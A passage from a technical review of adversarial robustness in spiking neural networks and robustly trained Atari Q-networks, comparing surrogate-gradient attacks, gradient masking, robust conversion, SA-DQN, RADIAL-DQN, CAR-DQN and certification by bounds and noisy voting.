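The two studies also have opposite results on which networks produce the stronger attacks. In the 2019 study, perturbations computed on spiking networks did more damage than those computed on standard networks. In the 2020 study, they did less. FGSM perturbations from a standard network reduced another standard network's accuracy to 18.9%, while perturbations from spiking networks left it above 31%. The method of computing the spiking gradient changed between the two studies.

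### Random pulses and leaky units

Sharmin and colleagues attribute the advantage to two features of their networks, one of which is the input code. At each simulation step, the encoder draws a random number for every pixel and sends a pulse if the pixel's brightness exceeds that number. Over many steps, the fraction of steps with a pulse approaches the pixel's brightness.

With few steps this code is coarse and noisy. A pixel of brightness 0.5 sends 50 pulses in 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise that average only to 53, so the change at any one pixel is smaller than the noise. But the attacker can coordinate the changes across all the pixels, while the noise in each pixel is independent. In a weighted sum of all 3,072 input values, with weights of equal size, the coordinated change is about 35 times the standard deviation of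 the noise. Random pulses therefore can't hide the perturbation from a network that combines many pixels.

Shortening the simulation from 150 steps to 50 raised the spike-trained VGG5's accuracy under black-box FGSM by about five points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.4 points. The converted network needs hundreds of steps, and its accuracy under attack stayed about the same between 300 and 2,000 steps. That accuracy rose from about 21% to 28% when Sharmin and colleagues rounded each pixel to four brightness levels instead of 16 before encoding. A standard network can receive rounded pixels too, so this part of the benefit does not require spikes.

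The second feature is the leak, which leaves a unit with a share λ of its voltage at each step. With a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.1, the unit fires after 11 steps if λ is 0.99, after 14 if λ is 0.95, and never if λ is 0.9. Lowering λ to 0.95 raised VGG5's accuracy under black-box attacks by three to six points, while clean accuracy changed by no more than about two points.

Later results don't show the same benefit from leak. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) tested three ways of training spiking networks against attacks on TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 categories). With non-leaky units, the networks correctly classified 14.6% to 17.8% of the attacked pictures. With leaky units (λ = 0.99) and the same eight steps, all three did worse, at 11.4% to 16.3%. The leaky units also had a different reset rule,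 so the leak may not have caused the drop, and λ = 0.99 is a very slight leak over eight steps.

Sharmin and colleagues also passed a clean and an attacked picture through a layer of ReLUs and a layer of leaky spiking units. The difference between the two pictures was 0.6 before and after the ReLUs, but 0.3 after the spiking units. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the spiking units also made the pictures darker. A layer that halved every value would shrink the difference just as much without making the pictures any easier to classify.

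### A gradient that vanishes away from the threshold

Neither explanation matters much if the attack itself was weak. As with the Atari networks, the true derivative of a pulse is zero almost everywhere, so a white-box attacker needs a surrogate. One common choice is a triangle,

$$\sigma'(z)=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\max(0,\ \gamma-|z|),$$

where $z$ is the distance of the voltage from the threshold and γ sets the width. Özdenizci and Legenstein used γ = 1 for training.

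Suppose a unit receives 100 pixel values with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, runs for one step, and has a voltage 1.2 below the threshold. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise the voltage by $100\times0.5\times0.031\approx1.6$, which is enough to make the unit fire. But the triangle with γ = 1 has a slope of zero at this distance, so FGSM computes a gradient of zero for every pixel and changes nothing. Repeating the step fifty times from the same picture doesn't help, because the gradient is zero each time. The unit appears to resist the attack even though a harmful perturbation exists.

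Other surrogates do give a signal here:

| Surrogate | Slope 1.2 below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Triangle, γ = 1 | 0 |
| Triangle, γ = 2 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, $0.3\,e^{-\lvert z\rvert}$ | 0.09 |
| Arctangent | 0.07 |
| Steep exponential, $e^{-5\lvert z\rvert}$ | 0.002 |

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a slope of 0.002 would be enough to attack this unit on its own. In a network, though, a unit right at its threshold, where the steep exponential has a slope of 1, could contribute about 400 times as much to the gradient and flip its signs.

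A very wide surrogate has the opposite problem, because it includes many units that no perturbation within the budget could make fire. The best width depends on how far the network's voltages usually are from the threshold. An attacker can find this width only by measuring the voltages or trying several widths.

### Seven surrogates on the same networks

In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of surrogate matters. They attacked each network with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and changed only the surrogate. They measured success as the share of correctly classified pictures that the network misclassified after the attack. On a directly trained VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the attack succeeded on 94.6% of pictures with the arctangent surrogate and 89.9% with the triangle, but only 19.6%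 with an exponential surrogate and 17.4% with the fast sigmoid, another bell-shaped function. An evaluation that used only the exponential or the fast sigmoid would have made a very vulnerable network look robust.

No surrogate was best in every case. The fast sigmoid reached 83.5% on a converted VGG-16. The exponential surrogate that had failed on CIFAR-10 was the strongest at small budgets on two spiking networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

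Xu and colleagues then attacked spiking networks trained with four defences. The diffusion-model method trains on adversarial pictures and adds training examples from an image generator. Friendly adversarial training stops each training attack soon after it has fooled the network. HIRE, designed for spiking networks, alters the input during the simulation, and temporal information concentration (TIC) controls how information is spread over the simulation steps. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the share of pictures that survived Auto-PGD gives the approximate accuracy on all CIFAR-10 pictures:

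| Defence | Clean accuracy | Left after the weakest surrogate | Left after the strongest surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-model training | 66.8% | 44% | 29% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 73.2% | 33% | 20% |
| HIRE | 89.0% | 61% | 1% |
| TIC | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

HIRE looks like the best defence by a wide margin when the attack uses the weakest surrogate, but it gives almost no protection when the attack uses the strongest. The diffusion-model method performs best in that case, although it greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

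Attacking with the surrogate used in training does not guarantee a strong attack either. HIRE was trained with a kind of surrogate based on spike timing. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate of this kind was the strongest against HIRE, with a success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 68.0%, while the triangle surrogate reached 95.9%.

An attacker can also switch surrogates during an attack. At each step, the method of Xu and colleagues computes a candidate change $A_u$ for every surrogate $u$ in a set $U$ and selects the one that raises the loss most:

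$$u^{(i)}=\arg\max_{u\in U}\;L\big(x^{(i)}+A_u(x^{(i)})\big).$$

They tested this against pairs of defended networks and counted a success only if both misclassified the picture. For a pair trained with HIRE and friendly adversarial training, the success rate rose from 22.6% with one surrogate to 47.1% with several. For most other CIFAR-10 pairs, it rose by between two and seven percentage points. The attack also succeeded on at least a quarter of the pictures for two pairs that included a network trained with sparsity regularisation, a defence that aims to reduce how many inputs and units carry an attack. Because both networks had to fail, the sparse network alone must have failed at least as often.

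### Attacks that go around the surrogate

An attacker who computes perturbations on a standard network doesn't need a surrogate gradient. Xu and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a standard VGG-16 fooled converted spiking versions with five and ten simulation steps on more than 98% of pictures. White-box attacks on the same spiking networks succeeded on only about 60%, although attacks on the converted VGG-16 in the surrogate-gradient comparison had succeeded on 94%. A converted network is therefore still very vulnerable to anyone who has the original network or a similar one.

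Directly trained spiking networks were less vulnerable to transferred perturbations. Perturbations made with the same standard VGG-16 fooled a directly trained spiking VGG-16 on 65.4% of pictures and a directly trained spiking ResNet on 14.4%. But white-box attacks fooled the ResNet on 92%, so it resisted the transferred perturbations because it differed from the VGG-16, not because it was robust in general. The early black-box advantages of spiking networks may have had a similar cause.

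### Robust conversion and 19 attacks per picture

Özdenizci and Legenstein built a defence around conversion. They first train a standard network on pictures altered by PGD, with a budget of 2/255. They copy its weights into a spiking network and set each layer's threshold from the largest inputs the layer usually receives, scaled down so that more pulses get through. They then adjust weights and thresholds together by minimising

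$$L_{\text{class}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(\tilde x)\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error on a clean image $x$ with label $y$. The second term, weighted by β, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when $x$ is replaced by an attacked version $\tilde x$.

They tested these networks by attacking every picture in 19 ways. Sixteen attacks used triangular, exponential or rectangular surrogates of different widths and heights. Of the other three, one passed the gradient straight through each spiking unit, one used average firing rates, and one replaced the units with ReLUs in the backward pass. A picture counted as misclassified if any attack succeeded.

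The table gives accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The simpler test used only the surrogate from training. TRADES and MART are forms of adversarial training that also penalise differences between the outputs for clean and altered images.

| Data, and training of the original network | Original standard network | Spiking, one surrogate | Spiking, 19 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
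| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 21.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 32.9% | 62.0% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 27.5% | 49.9% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 9.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 10.7% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 14.7% | 14.3% | 8.9% |

With one surrogate, the spiking network beats its original in five of six comparisons, twice by more than 20 points, but with 19 attacks it loses all six. It also loses all three comparisons on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

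The 19 attacks give the attacker more chances against the spiking networks than against the standard ones, which may explain part of the drop. Özdenizci and Legenstein acknowledge that the two tests are not equivalent. But a separate test on CIFAR-10 confirms that the single surrogate was misleading and gives clear evidence of gradient masking. Perturbations computed once on the original standard network left the three spiking networks with 29.8%, 38.2% and 32.3% accuracy, well below their accuracy when the attacker had full access but used only the training surrogate.

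The best surrogate for an FGSM attack varies greatly between networks. Narrowing the triangular surrogate from γ = 1 to 0.5 cut the accuracy of the converted network from PGD training from 53.6% to 39.3%. The same change made the attack almost useless against SNN-RAT, a directly trained network with its own defence, whose accuracy rose from 45.0% to 82.2%. SNN-RAT did worst against an exponential surrogate, which reduced its accuracy to 36.9%. All 19 attacks together reduced it to 32.8%.

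SNN-RAT had been among the strongest spiking defences. In its original evaluation, it kept 21.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, and Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced that figure. The 19 attacks, also with seven steps, reduced its accuracy to 13.5%. With 40 steps, SNN-RAT kept 9.5%, while the network converted from a TRADES-trained one kept 19.2%.

### Where the robustness comes from

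Özdenizci and Legenstein also changed the individual stages of their method. The percentages below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 after all 19 attacks, with 20-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

| Starting weights | Training of the spiking network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 0.0% |
| Random | Robust | 6.7% |
| Standard network, ordinary training | Robust | 0.7% |
| Standard network, PGD training | Ordinary | 10.0% |
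| Standard network, PGD training | Robust | 13.2% |

Most of the robustness came from the standard network's weights. The spiking network kept much of it even when the later training used only clean pictures. When the standard network had no adversarial training, the spiking network had almost no robustness, despite the same robust training afterwards. The first row also tests directly whether spikes alone protect a classifier, and without adversarial training the attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

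Spiking networks converted from standard networks were less accurate under attack than the originals and harder to train against large perturbations. A standard network trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 classified 53.4% of pictures correctly under PGD and 85.1% of clean pictures. The best spiking network that Özdenizci and Legenstein converted from such a network classified 26.9% correctly under PGD. They used only 2/255 for the spiking stage of training because larger perturbations made that stage unstable.

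In one test, a spiking network converted from a PGD-trained standard network did better than the original once the attack had used more than 1,000 queries. The test used Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error, without using gradients. After 5,000 queries, the spiking network still classified 50.2% of pictures correctly. Gradient attacks reduced this to 13.2%, apparently with the same perturbation budget, so Square Attack must have missed harmful perturbations for more than a third of the pictures. A spiking network's output changes in jumps, so many small steps in a useful direction may produce no visible improvement, and Square Attack discards them.

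Adversarial training had mixed effects on how well spiking networks classified images with non-adversarial corruption. Özdenizci and Legenstein tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of blur, noise, weather and image-processing effects. Average accuracy rose from 81.2% without adversarial training to 83.9% with their method. Accuracy improved most under Gaussian noise, from 72.3% to 86.3%, but fell from 80.9% to 74.9% in simulated fog. It also fell slightly for images with altered brightness, altered contrast or elastic distortion. The comparison did not include a standard network, so it doesn't show whether spikes help.

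### Moving units away from the threshold

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (February 2026) focuses on units whose voltage is close to the threshold. A small disturbance can make these units gain or lose a pulse, which is also why the guarantee for the navigation policy was so hard to meet. Training a network to keep its voltages further from the threshold could therefore make it more robust.

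Such training can also make an attack fail without making the network safer. Suppose the hypothetical unit with 100 pixels starts 0.2 below its threshold, and training moves it to 1.2 below. The attacker can shift the voltage by 1.6, which is enough to make the unit fire both before and after training. But the slope of the triangle surrogate with γ = 1 falls from 0.8 to zero, so an evaluation with this surrogate would show a large improvement. If training instead moved the unit to 2.0 below, the improvement would be real for this budget.

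To tell these cases apart, an evaluation needs surrogates wide enough to cover the new distances, or perturbations generated on another network. Measuring the distances directly would also help, because they can be compared with the largest voltage change the budget allows. Defences that make gradients sparse are similarly ambiguous, because having fewer paths from the pixels to the output may leave fewer ways to attack the network, or may just give the attacker less information.

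### An earlier defence that relied on randomness

Researchers have made similar mistakes with standard networks. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), Dhillon and colleagues randomly switched off some of a network's activations in each pass, favoring larger activations when choosing which to keep, and scaled up the rest. They tested this on image classifiers and on agents playing Atari games. Because each pass used a different set of activations, any single gradient an attacker computed was noisy.

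In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence on images by averaging the gradient over several random passes. Averaging works because the noise differs from pass to pass but the true gradient doesn't. For example, if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation twice the size of a pixel's true gradient, one pass gives the correct sign 69% of the time, and the average of 16 passes gives it 98% of the time.

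Spiking networks with random input pulses pose the same problem, in addition to the missing derivative. Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked such a network on TinyImageNet, without adversarial training. It kept 11.9% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, while an ordinary spiking network with constant input kept 0.05%. Their attack averaged only two random passes per step, which would give the correct sign 76% of the time in the example above. The random network may really be more robust, perhaps because of its unusual normalisation layers, but more passes might have removed much of the advantage. Reporting accuracy for 2, 8 and 32 passes would show whether the attack had reached its full strength.

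Random pruning masks a useful gradient with noise, but a spiking unit has no useful derivative, so averaging gradients alone would not help an attack on a spiking network with constant input. Both defences looked strong because the attacks did not account for how the defences worked.

### From classifiers to policies

Chen and colleagues attacked spiking Q-networks on 17 Atari games using only one surrogate. Those networks have the same step-shaped firing rule as these classifiers. On CIFAR-10, using a single surrogate overestimated the converted networks' accuracy under attack by 24 to 42 points and reversed their ranking against the original networks. The Atari networks differ in their output layer, training and leak, so the error could be smaller or larger, but it could be large enough to account for much of the spiking networks' advantage.

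The remedy carries over to policies more easily. An attacker with full access to a policy can run it on each candidate frame before choosing one, so trying 19 attacks per frame is possible in a test. At 20 steps per attack, each decision takes 380 gradient computations, which is slow but manageable because the emulator can be paused. For converted policies, a simpler check is to use perturbations computed on the original DQN, because the CIFAR results suggest that many of them would also work on the spiking copy.

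The amount of damage these attacks do to image classifiers does not carry over to reinforcement learning. A wrong category always counts as an error, but swapping two actions with nearly equal Q-values may not lower the game score. Xu and colleagues pick the perturbation that raises the loss most, which would therefore not necessarily be the one that lowers the score most.

Comparing attack budgets between classifiers and policies also requires care, because their inputs differ in size. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 input values, and a DQN's input has 28,224. A budget of 8/255 on the picture allows a total change of 24,576 grey levels, slightly less than the 28,224 allowed by 1/255 on the DQN's input. A policy could therefore be as exposed at 1/255 as a classifier at 8/255, if both respond equally strongly to each value.

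The results on robust conversion suggest that it would be better to convert spiking policies from a Q-network that already withstands perturbations. Both Patel and colleagues and Tan and colleagues converted DQNs trained only on normal frames. On CIFAR-10, a spiking network that started from ordinary weights kept almost no accuracy under strong attacks, even after its own robust training. To show that spikes add anything, a spiking copy of a robust Q-network would have to beat the original under equally strong attacks.

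## Standard Q-networks trained to withstand perturbation

Standard Q-networks that resist small pixel changes have existed since at least 2020, so beating an ordinary DQN is a low bar for a spiking policy. When an attacker can change each pixel in Pong by one grey level, an ordinary DQN loses every point, but several robustly trained networks of the same architecture still win every point.

### An adversary that changes only the view

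Most of this work uses the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang and colleagues. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. For each state $s$, the state-adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may show the agent in place of $s$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state. In the Atari experiments, $B(s)$ contains every image that differs from the true one by at most ε at each pixel.

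Against the strongest adversary, a fixed policy $\pi$ has the value

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_\pi(s')\Big].$$

This adversary accounts for all future reward, whereas FGSM and PGD are designed only to change the next action. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to the correct value, so in a small problem we can calculate exactly how well a given policy performs against the adversary.

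Finding the best policy is harder, and one may not exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with a three-state example. At each step, the agent either stays where it is or moves to the next state. It earns a point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.99, a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100, which the agent can achieve from any state without an adversary. The adversary can make any state look like any other. The table shows the values of three policies against this adversary.

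| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action that is right for the state it sees | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move at random | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 |

A policy can earn 100 from state 2 only by always staying, whatever the observation. That policy earns nothing from state 1, where the random policy earns 50, so no policy is best from every starting state.

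The proof covers only policies that choose each action based on the current observation alone. An agent that remembered its last reward could stay once, see that it had earned nothing, and then move. It would earn 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two states. Memory can therefore help against an adversary as well as against missing frames.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same model but alternates between training the agent and training an adversary, so the agent practises against an attacker that has learned to lower the total reward.

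### When clean and robust play coincide

In the three-state example, the adversary can make one state look exactly like another. A change of one grey level per pixel cannot do that in Pong, because the ball stays in plain view. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, build on this difference. (They are not the group behind Causal-DQN.) If $Q^*$ stands for the correct Q-values, they assume that

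$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every }\hat s\in B(s).$$

The assumption is that no permitted change to the image alters which action is truly best. Under this assumption, they prove that the best policy for clean images is also the best policy against the strongest adversary. In principle, then, an agent can be robust without performing worse on clean images, and ordinary DQNs fail because their learned Q-values are wrong for images close to the frames they trained on.

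Li and colleagues also prove that exceptions to the assumption take up very little of the space of possible images. This gives the assumption only limited support, because the frames a game can produce are also a tiny part of that space, so many of them could be exceptions. The proof also excludes states with several equally good actions, which may be nearly all states in Pong, because its six actions have only three distinct effects. Their examples of attacked frames from Pong, Freeway and Road Runner are more convincing, because the ball, cars and trucks are in the same places as before the attack.

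The assumption fails under occlusion. If a bar hides the ball, the agent may see the same image whether the ball is above or below the paddle, even though the best action is different in each case. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a policy can be robust to occlusion without losing points.

### Three changes to the training loss

Training on attacked frames works badly as a defense for DQNs. Zhang and colleagues tested a DQN trained with attacks on half of its frames. In Pong, it averaged only 10.1 points on clean frames, and a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 still made it lose every point. In Road Runner, it scored 22,944 points on clean frames and 14 under attack.

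Their own method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss. For a frame $s$ with preferred action $a^*$, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}.$$

The inner part is the action gap with its sign reversed, measured at the most harmful image within the budget. Training lowers the penalty until the preferred action leads by a small margin $c$ even on that image. Beyond that margin the penalty is constant, so it does nothing to widen the gap further.

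The most harmful image is hard to find. SA-DQN can search for it with PGD, which may miss it, or calculate bounds on the Q-values that hold for every image within the perturbation budget but may overestimate the harm.

The simplest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation. Each pixel starts as an interval, its value plus or minus ε. The weighted input to a first-layer unit with weights $w$ can then change by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in either direction, which gives an interval for that input. The ReLU replaces any negative end of the interval with zero, and the next layer repeats the calculation with the new intervals. The resulting intervals are often too wide because the method treats the units as if they could vary independently. Suppose two hidden units both equal an input between 0.4 and 0.6, the Q-value of "up" is the first unit, and the Q-value of "down" is the second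 unit minus 0.1. The Q-value of "up" is always higher by 0.1, but the intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5, which overlap.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use this kind of overlap as the penalty. Their method is called RADIAL, and its DQN version is RADIAL-DQN. If $a$ is the action the agent took, $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the upper and lower bounds, and $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative numbers into zero, the penalty is

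$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_y d_y\,\Big(\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 d_y\Big)^+,\qquad d_y=\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)^+.$$

The factor $d_y$ measures how much worse action $y$ is than the chosen one. Swapping two nearly equal actions does little harm, so their overlap adds little to the penalty. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10 and a lower bound of 9.8. A near-duplicate with a Q-value of 9.98 and an upper bound of 10.18 adds $0.02\times0.39$, or about 0.008, to the penalty. A bad action with a Q-value of 8 and an upper bound of 10.1 adds $2\times1.3=2.6$. SA-DQN's penalty, by contrast, pushes the network to separate the chosen action even from its near-duplicate.

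CAR-DQN, the method of Li and colleagues, does not add a penalty but changes the DQN loss itself:

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_i',a';\theta^-)-Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)\Big|.$$

CAR-DQN still computes its target from the clean next frame, but it trains the network to match that target on the most harmful version of the current frame. Li and colleagues point out that RADIAL's penalty protects the network's currently preferred action, even if it is a mistake. CAR-DQN only requires the Q-values to be accurate.

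The weights $\alpha_i$ emphasise the examples with the largest errors. Li and colleagues argue for this emphasis because a network with a small average error can still have a harmful image close to almost every state. As evidence, they report that DQNs trained on average or squared errors lost every point in Pong under PGD. However, those networks apparently trained without perturbed images, so the comparison changes both the error measure and the training images.

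Another of their experiments better separates the effect of the perturbed images from that of the weights. An agent trained with the perturbed images but with all examples weighted equally averaged 20.7 points in Pong under PGD at 1/255, compared with 21.0 for the full method. In Road Runner, it scored 36,760, compared with 48,230. Most of the robustness therefore comes from using perturbed images in the loss, and the weights improve it further in Road Runner, the harder game.

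### Pong and Road Runner under attack

Li and colleagues attacked all of these networks with ten-step PGD and MinBest, both of which make the preferred action less likely. They attribute MinBest to Huang and colleagues, who published the first attacks on Atari policies. The robust networks were trained with a budget of 1/255, so the larger budgets exceed what they were trained on. "Search" and "bounds" indicate how the training handled the most harmful image. The scores are averages over 50 games.

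| Game and network | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | MinBest, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 |
| Pong, SA-DQN (search) | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.4 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, SA-DQN (bounds) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | −9.5 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 |
| Pong, CAR-DQN (search) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | −21.0 | −0.8 |
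| Pong, CAR-DQN (bounds) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Road Runner, ordinary DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road Runner, SA-DQN (search) | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 | 0 | 214 |
| Road Runner, SA-DQN (bounds) | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 12,324 |
| Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 25,434 |
| Road Runner, CAR-DQN (search) | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 | 23,218 |
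| Road Runner, CAR-DQN (bounds) | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 21,102 |

Pong with perturbations of up to 1/255 is now too easy a test, because every robust network gets a perfect score. The networks differ clearly under larger perturbations and on Road Runner. Networks trained with bounds withstand perturbations of up to 3/255 better than those trained with a PGD search, probably because the search misses some harmful images during training.

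The ranking also depends on the attack. At 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still wins every point in Pong under PGD but averages only 4.9 under MinBest. For SA-DQN trained with bounds, PGD does more damage than MinBest. The lower of the two scores is therefore the better estimate of a network's robustness, though it may still be too high.

An ordinary DQN is also an unusually fragile baseline. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked an A3C agent that had no robust training and always took its most probable action. In Pong, it won every point at perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 3/255 and collapsed only at 5/255. In Road Runner, it lost about 10% of its score at 1/255 and 91% at 3/255. They suggest two reasons why it was more robust than a DQN. The network has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area and so block many small changes. A3C training is also more random, which may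 teach the agent to recover from occasional wrong moves. Neither reason involves spikes, so a spiking network that beats an ordinary DQN at one small perturbation size may also do so because of other features of its design or training.

But A3C is not always sturdier: white-box FGSM hurt it as badly as DQN in the Breakout tests of He and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues don't state the attack budget in their main text, so their spiking Q-network has no clear place in the table. Input size also affects the comparison, because at the same ε an attacker can make a larger total change to four frames than to one. Li and colleagues' networks receive a single frame of 7,056 values, a quarter of the usual four-frame input.

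### The cost in points and training time

In some games, robust training lowers scores on clean frames. SA-DQN trained with bounds averaged 30.0 points in Freeway, compared with 33.9 for the ordinary DQN. In Road Runner, most of the robust networks scored higher than the ordinary DQN on clean frames, but extra training may explain this. The robust networks started from a DQN trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million, whereas the ordinary DQN in the table appears to be the one they started from. Comparing them with an ordinary DQN given the same extra training would show whether the robust loss itself improved play.

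Training with a larger perturbation budget lowers the score on clean frames more. When Li and colleagues raised the budget from 1/255 to 5/255 in Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN's clean score fell from 46,224 to 35,160, and CAR-DQN's fell from 49,398 to 42,545. Their scores under PGD at 5/255 rose to 34,826 and 39,235. The clean scores fell even though clean and robust play should coincide in theory. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) examines the same conflict in algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly.

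RADIAL-DQN is also sensitive to the size of its safety margin, which is $\tfrac12 d_y$ in the formula above. When Li and colleagues changed the factor of one half to 0.25 in Road Runner, the clean score fell from 46,224 to 14,678. With a factor of 0.75, it fell to 3,992, and the agent scored exactly 3,992 under every attack too. Li and colleagues suggest that the strict penalty had reduced the policy to something very simple. This agent's decay rate is zero, but it plays far worse than a RADIAL-DQN with the original margin that loses half its score. A robustness claim for a spiking policy should therefore come with a clean score close to that of a well-trained standard network.

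On the same hardware, the 4.5 million robust training steps took about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 14 for CAR-DQN and 12 for RADIAL-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues measured 35 hours for SA-DQN and 17 for RADIAL-DQN, including the ordinary training that came first. During play, the agents still need only one pass through the network per decision.

### Guarantees that don't depend on an attack

The same bounds can certify a trained policy. If the lower bound on the preferred action's value is above the upper bounds for all the other actions, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified every action of the SA-DQN trained with bounds at 1/255, so no attacker with that budget could have lowered its score in the games they tested.

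Such complete guarantees are rare. In Road Runner, Zhang and colleagues reported that 48% of SA-DQN's actions were certified, Oikarinen and colleagues reported 60%, and Li and colleagues reported 82%, so the share seems to depend heavily on the particular network or the bounds. At 3/255 in Pong, no actions were certified, but neither PGD nor MinBest lowered the agent's score. Either the bounds were too wide or the attacks failed to find harmful images.

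The certified share also treats all actions as equally important. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore proposed the greedy worst-case reward, which estimates the score under attack. At each step, a program uses the bounds to list every action that a perturbation might trigger, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value. For SA-DQN in Road Runner, this gave a score of 0 at 1/255, compared with 44,300 under PGD. RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770. The undefended A3C agent that had won every point in Pong under PGD lost every point in this test, so its apparent robustness may have been partly due to a weak attack.

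The greedy worst-case reward can be too low if the bounds are wide, because the program then takes actions that no real perturbation could cause. It can also be too high, because the action with the lowest Q-value does not always lead to the lowest total score. A strict lower bound requires trying every sequence of listed actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. Oikarinen and colleagues computed this bound only for the first 80 frames of Freeway. At two of the five budgets they tested, the greedy estimate was too high in 3 of 40 episodes, and at the other three it matched the strict bound.

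### Voting over noisy copies

In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) change how the agent uses the Q-network instead of retraining it. Their agent, S-DQN, makes many copies of each frame, adds different random noise to each copy and runs them all through the network. It then takes the action that has the highest Q-value for the most copies.

Earlier agents of this kind had low clean scores because their Q-networks had not trained on noisy images. S-DQN therefore uses a second network, a denoiser, to remove noise from the image before it reaches the Q-network. The denoiser's training loss combines the usual DQN error with the difference between its output and the clean image. The Q-network's weights stay fixed during this training.

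Voting also gives a guarantee. A small shift in the frame moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares can change only gradually. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two actions receive shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the votes, the action stays the same as long as the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

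where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.1 and a vote of 90% to 5%, for example, $R$ is about 0.15. Spread evenly over one 84 × 84 frame, that is 0.44 of a grey level per pixel. A guarantee against one grey level at every pixel requires an $R$ of 0.33, and even a vote of 99% to 1% gives only 0.23. In practice the agent also has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies.

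Sun and colleagues found that testing with ordinary PGD greatly overestimates the robustness of S-DQN, because the attack does not account for S-DQN's noise and vote. Their adapted attack adds noise to the frame before computing the gradient and targets the action that won the vote. The table shows scores with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

| Game | Clean | Ordinary PGD | Adapted PGD |
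|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

S-DQN holds up very well in Pong, even with an attack budget more than twice the largest in Li and colleagues' table. In Freeway, it loses 6% of its score under the ordinary attack but 81% under the adapted one, so testing with only the ordinary attack would overestimate its robustness. Tests of spiking classifiers made the same mistake when the attacks used a poorly chosen surrogate gradient.

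### Changes that a pixel budget does not cover

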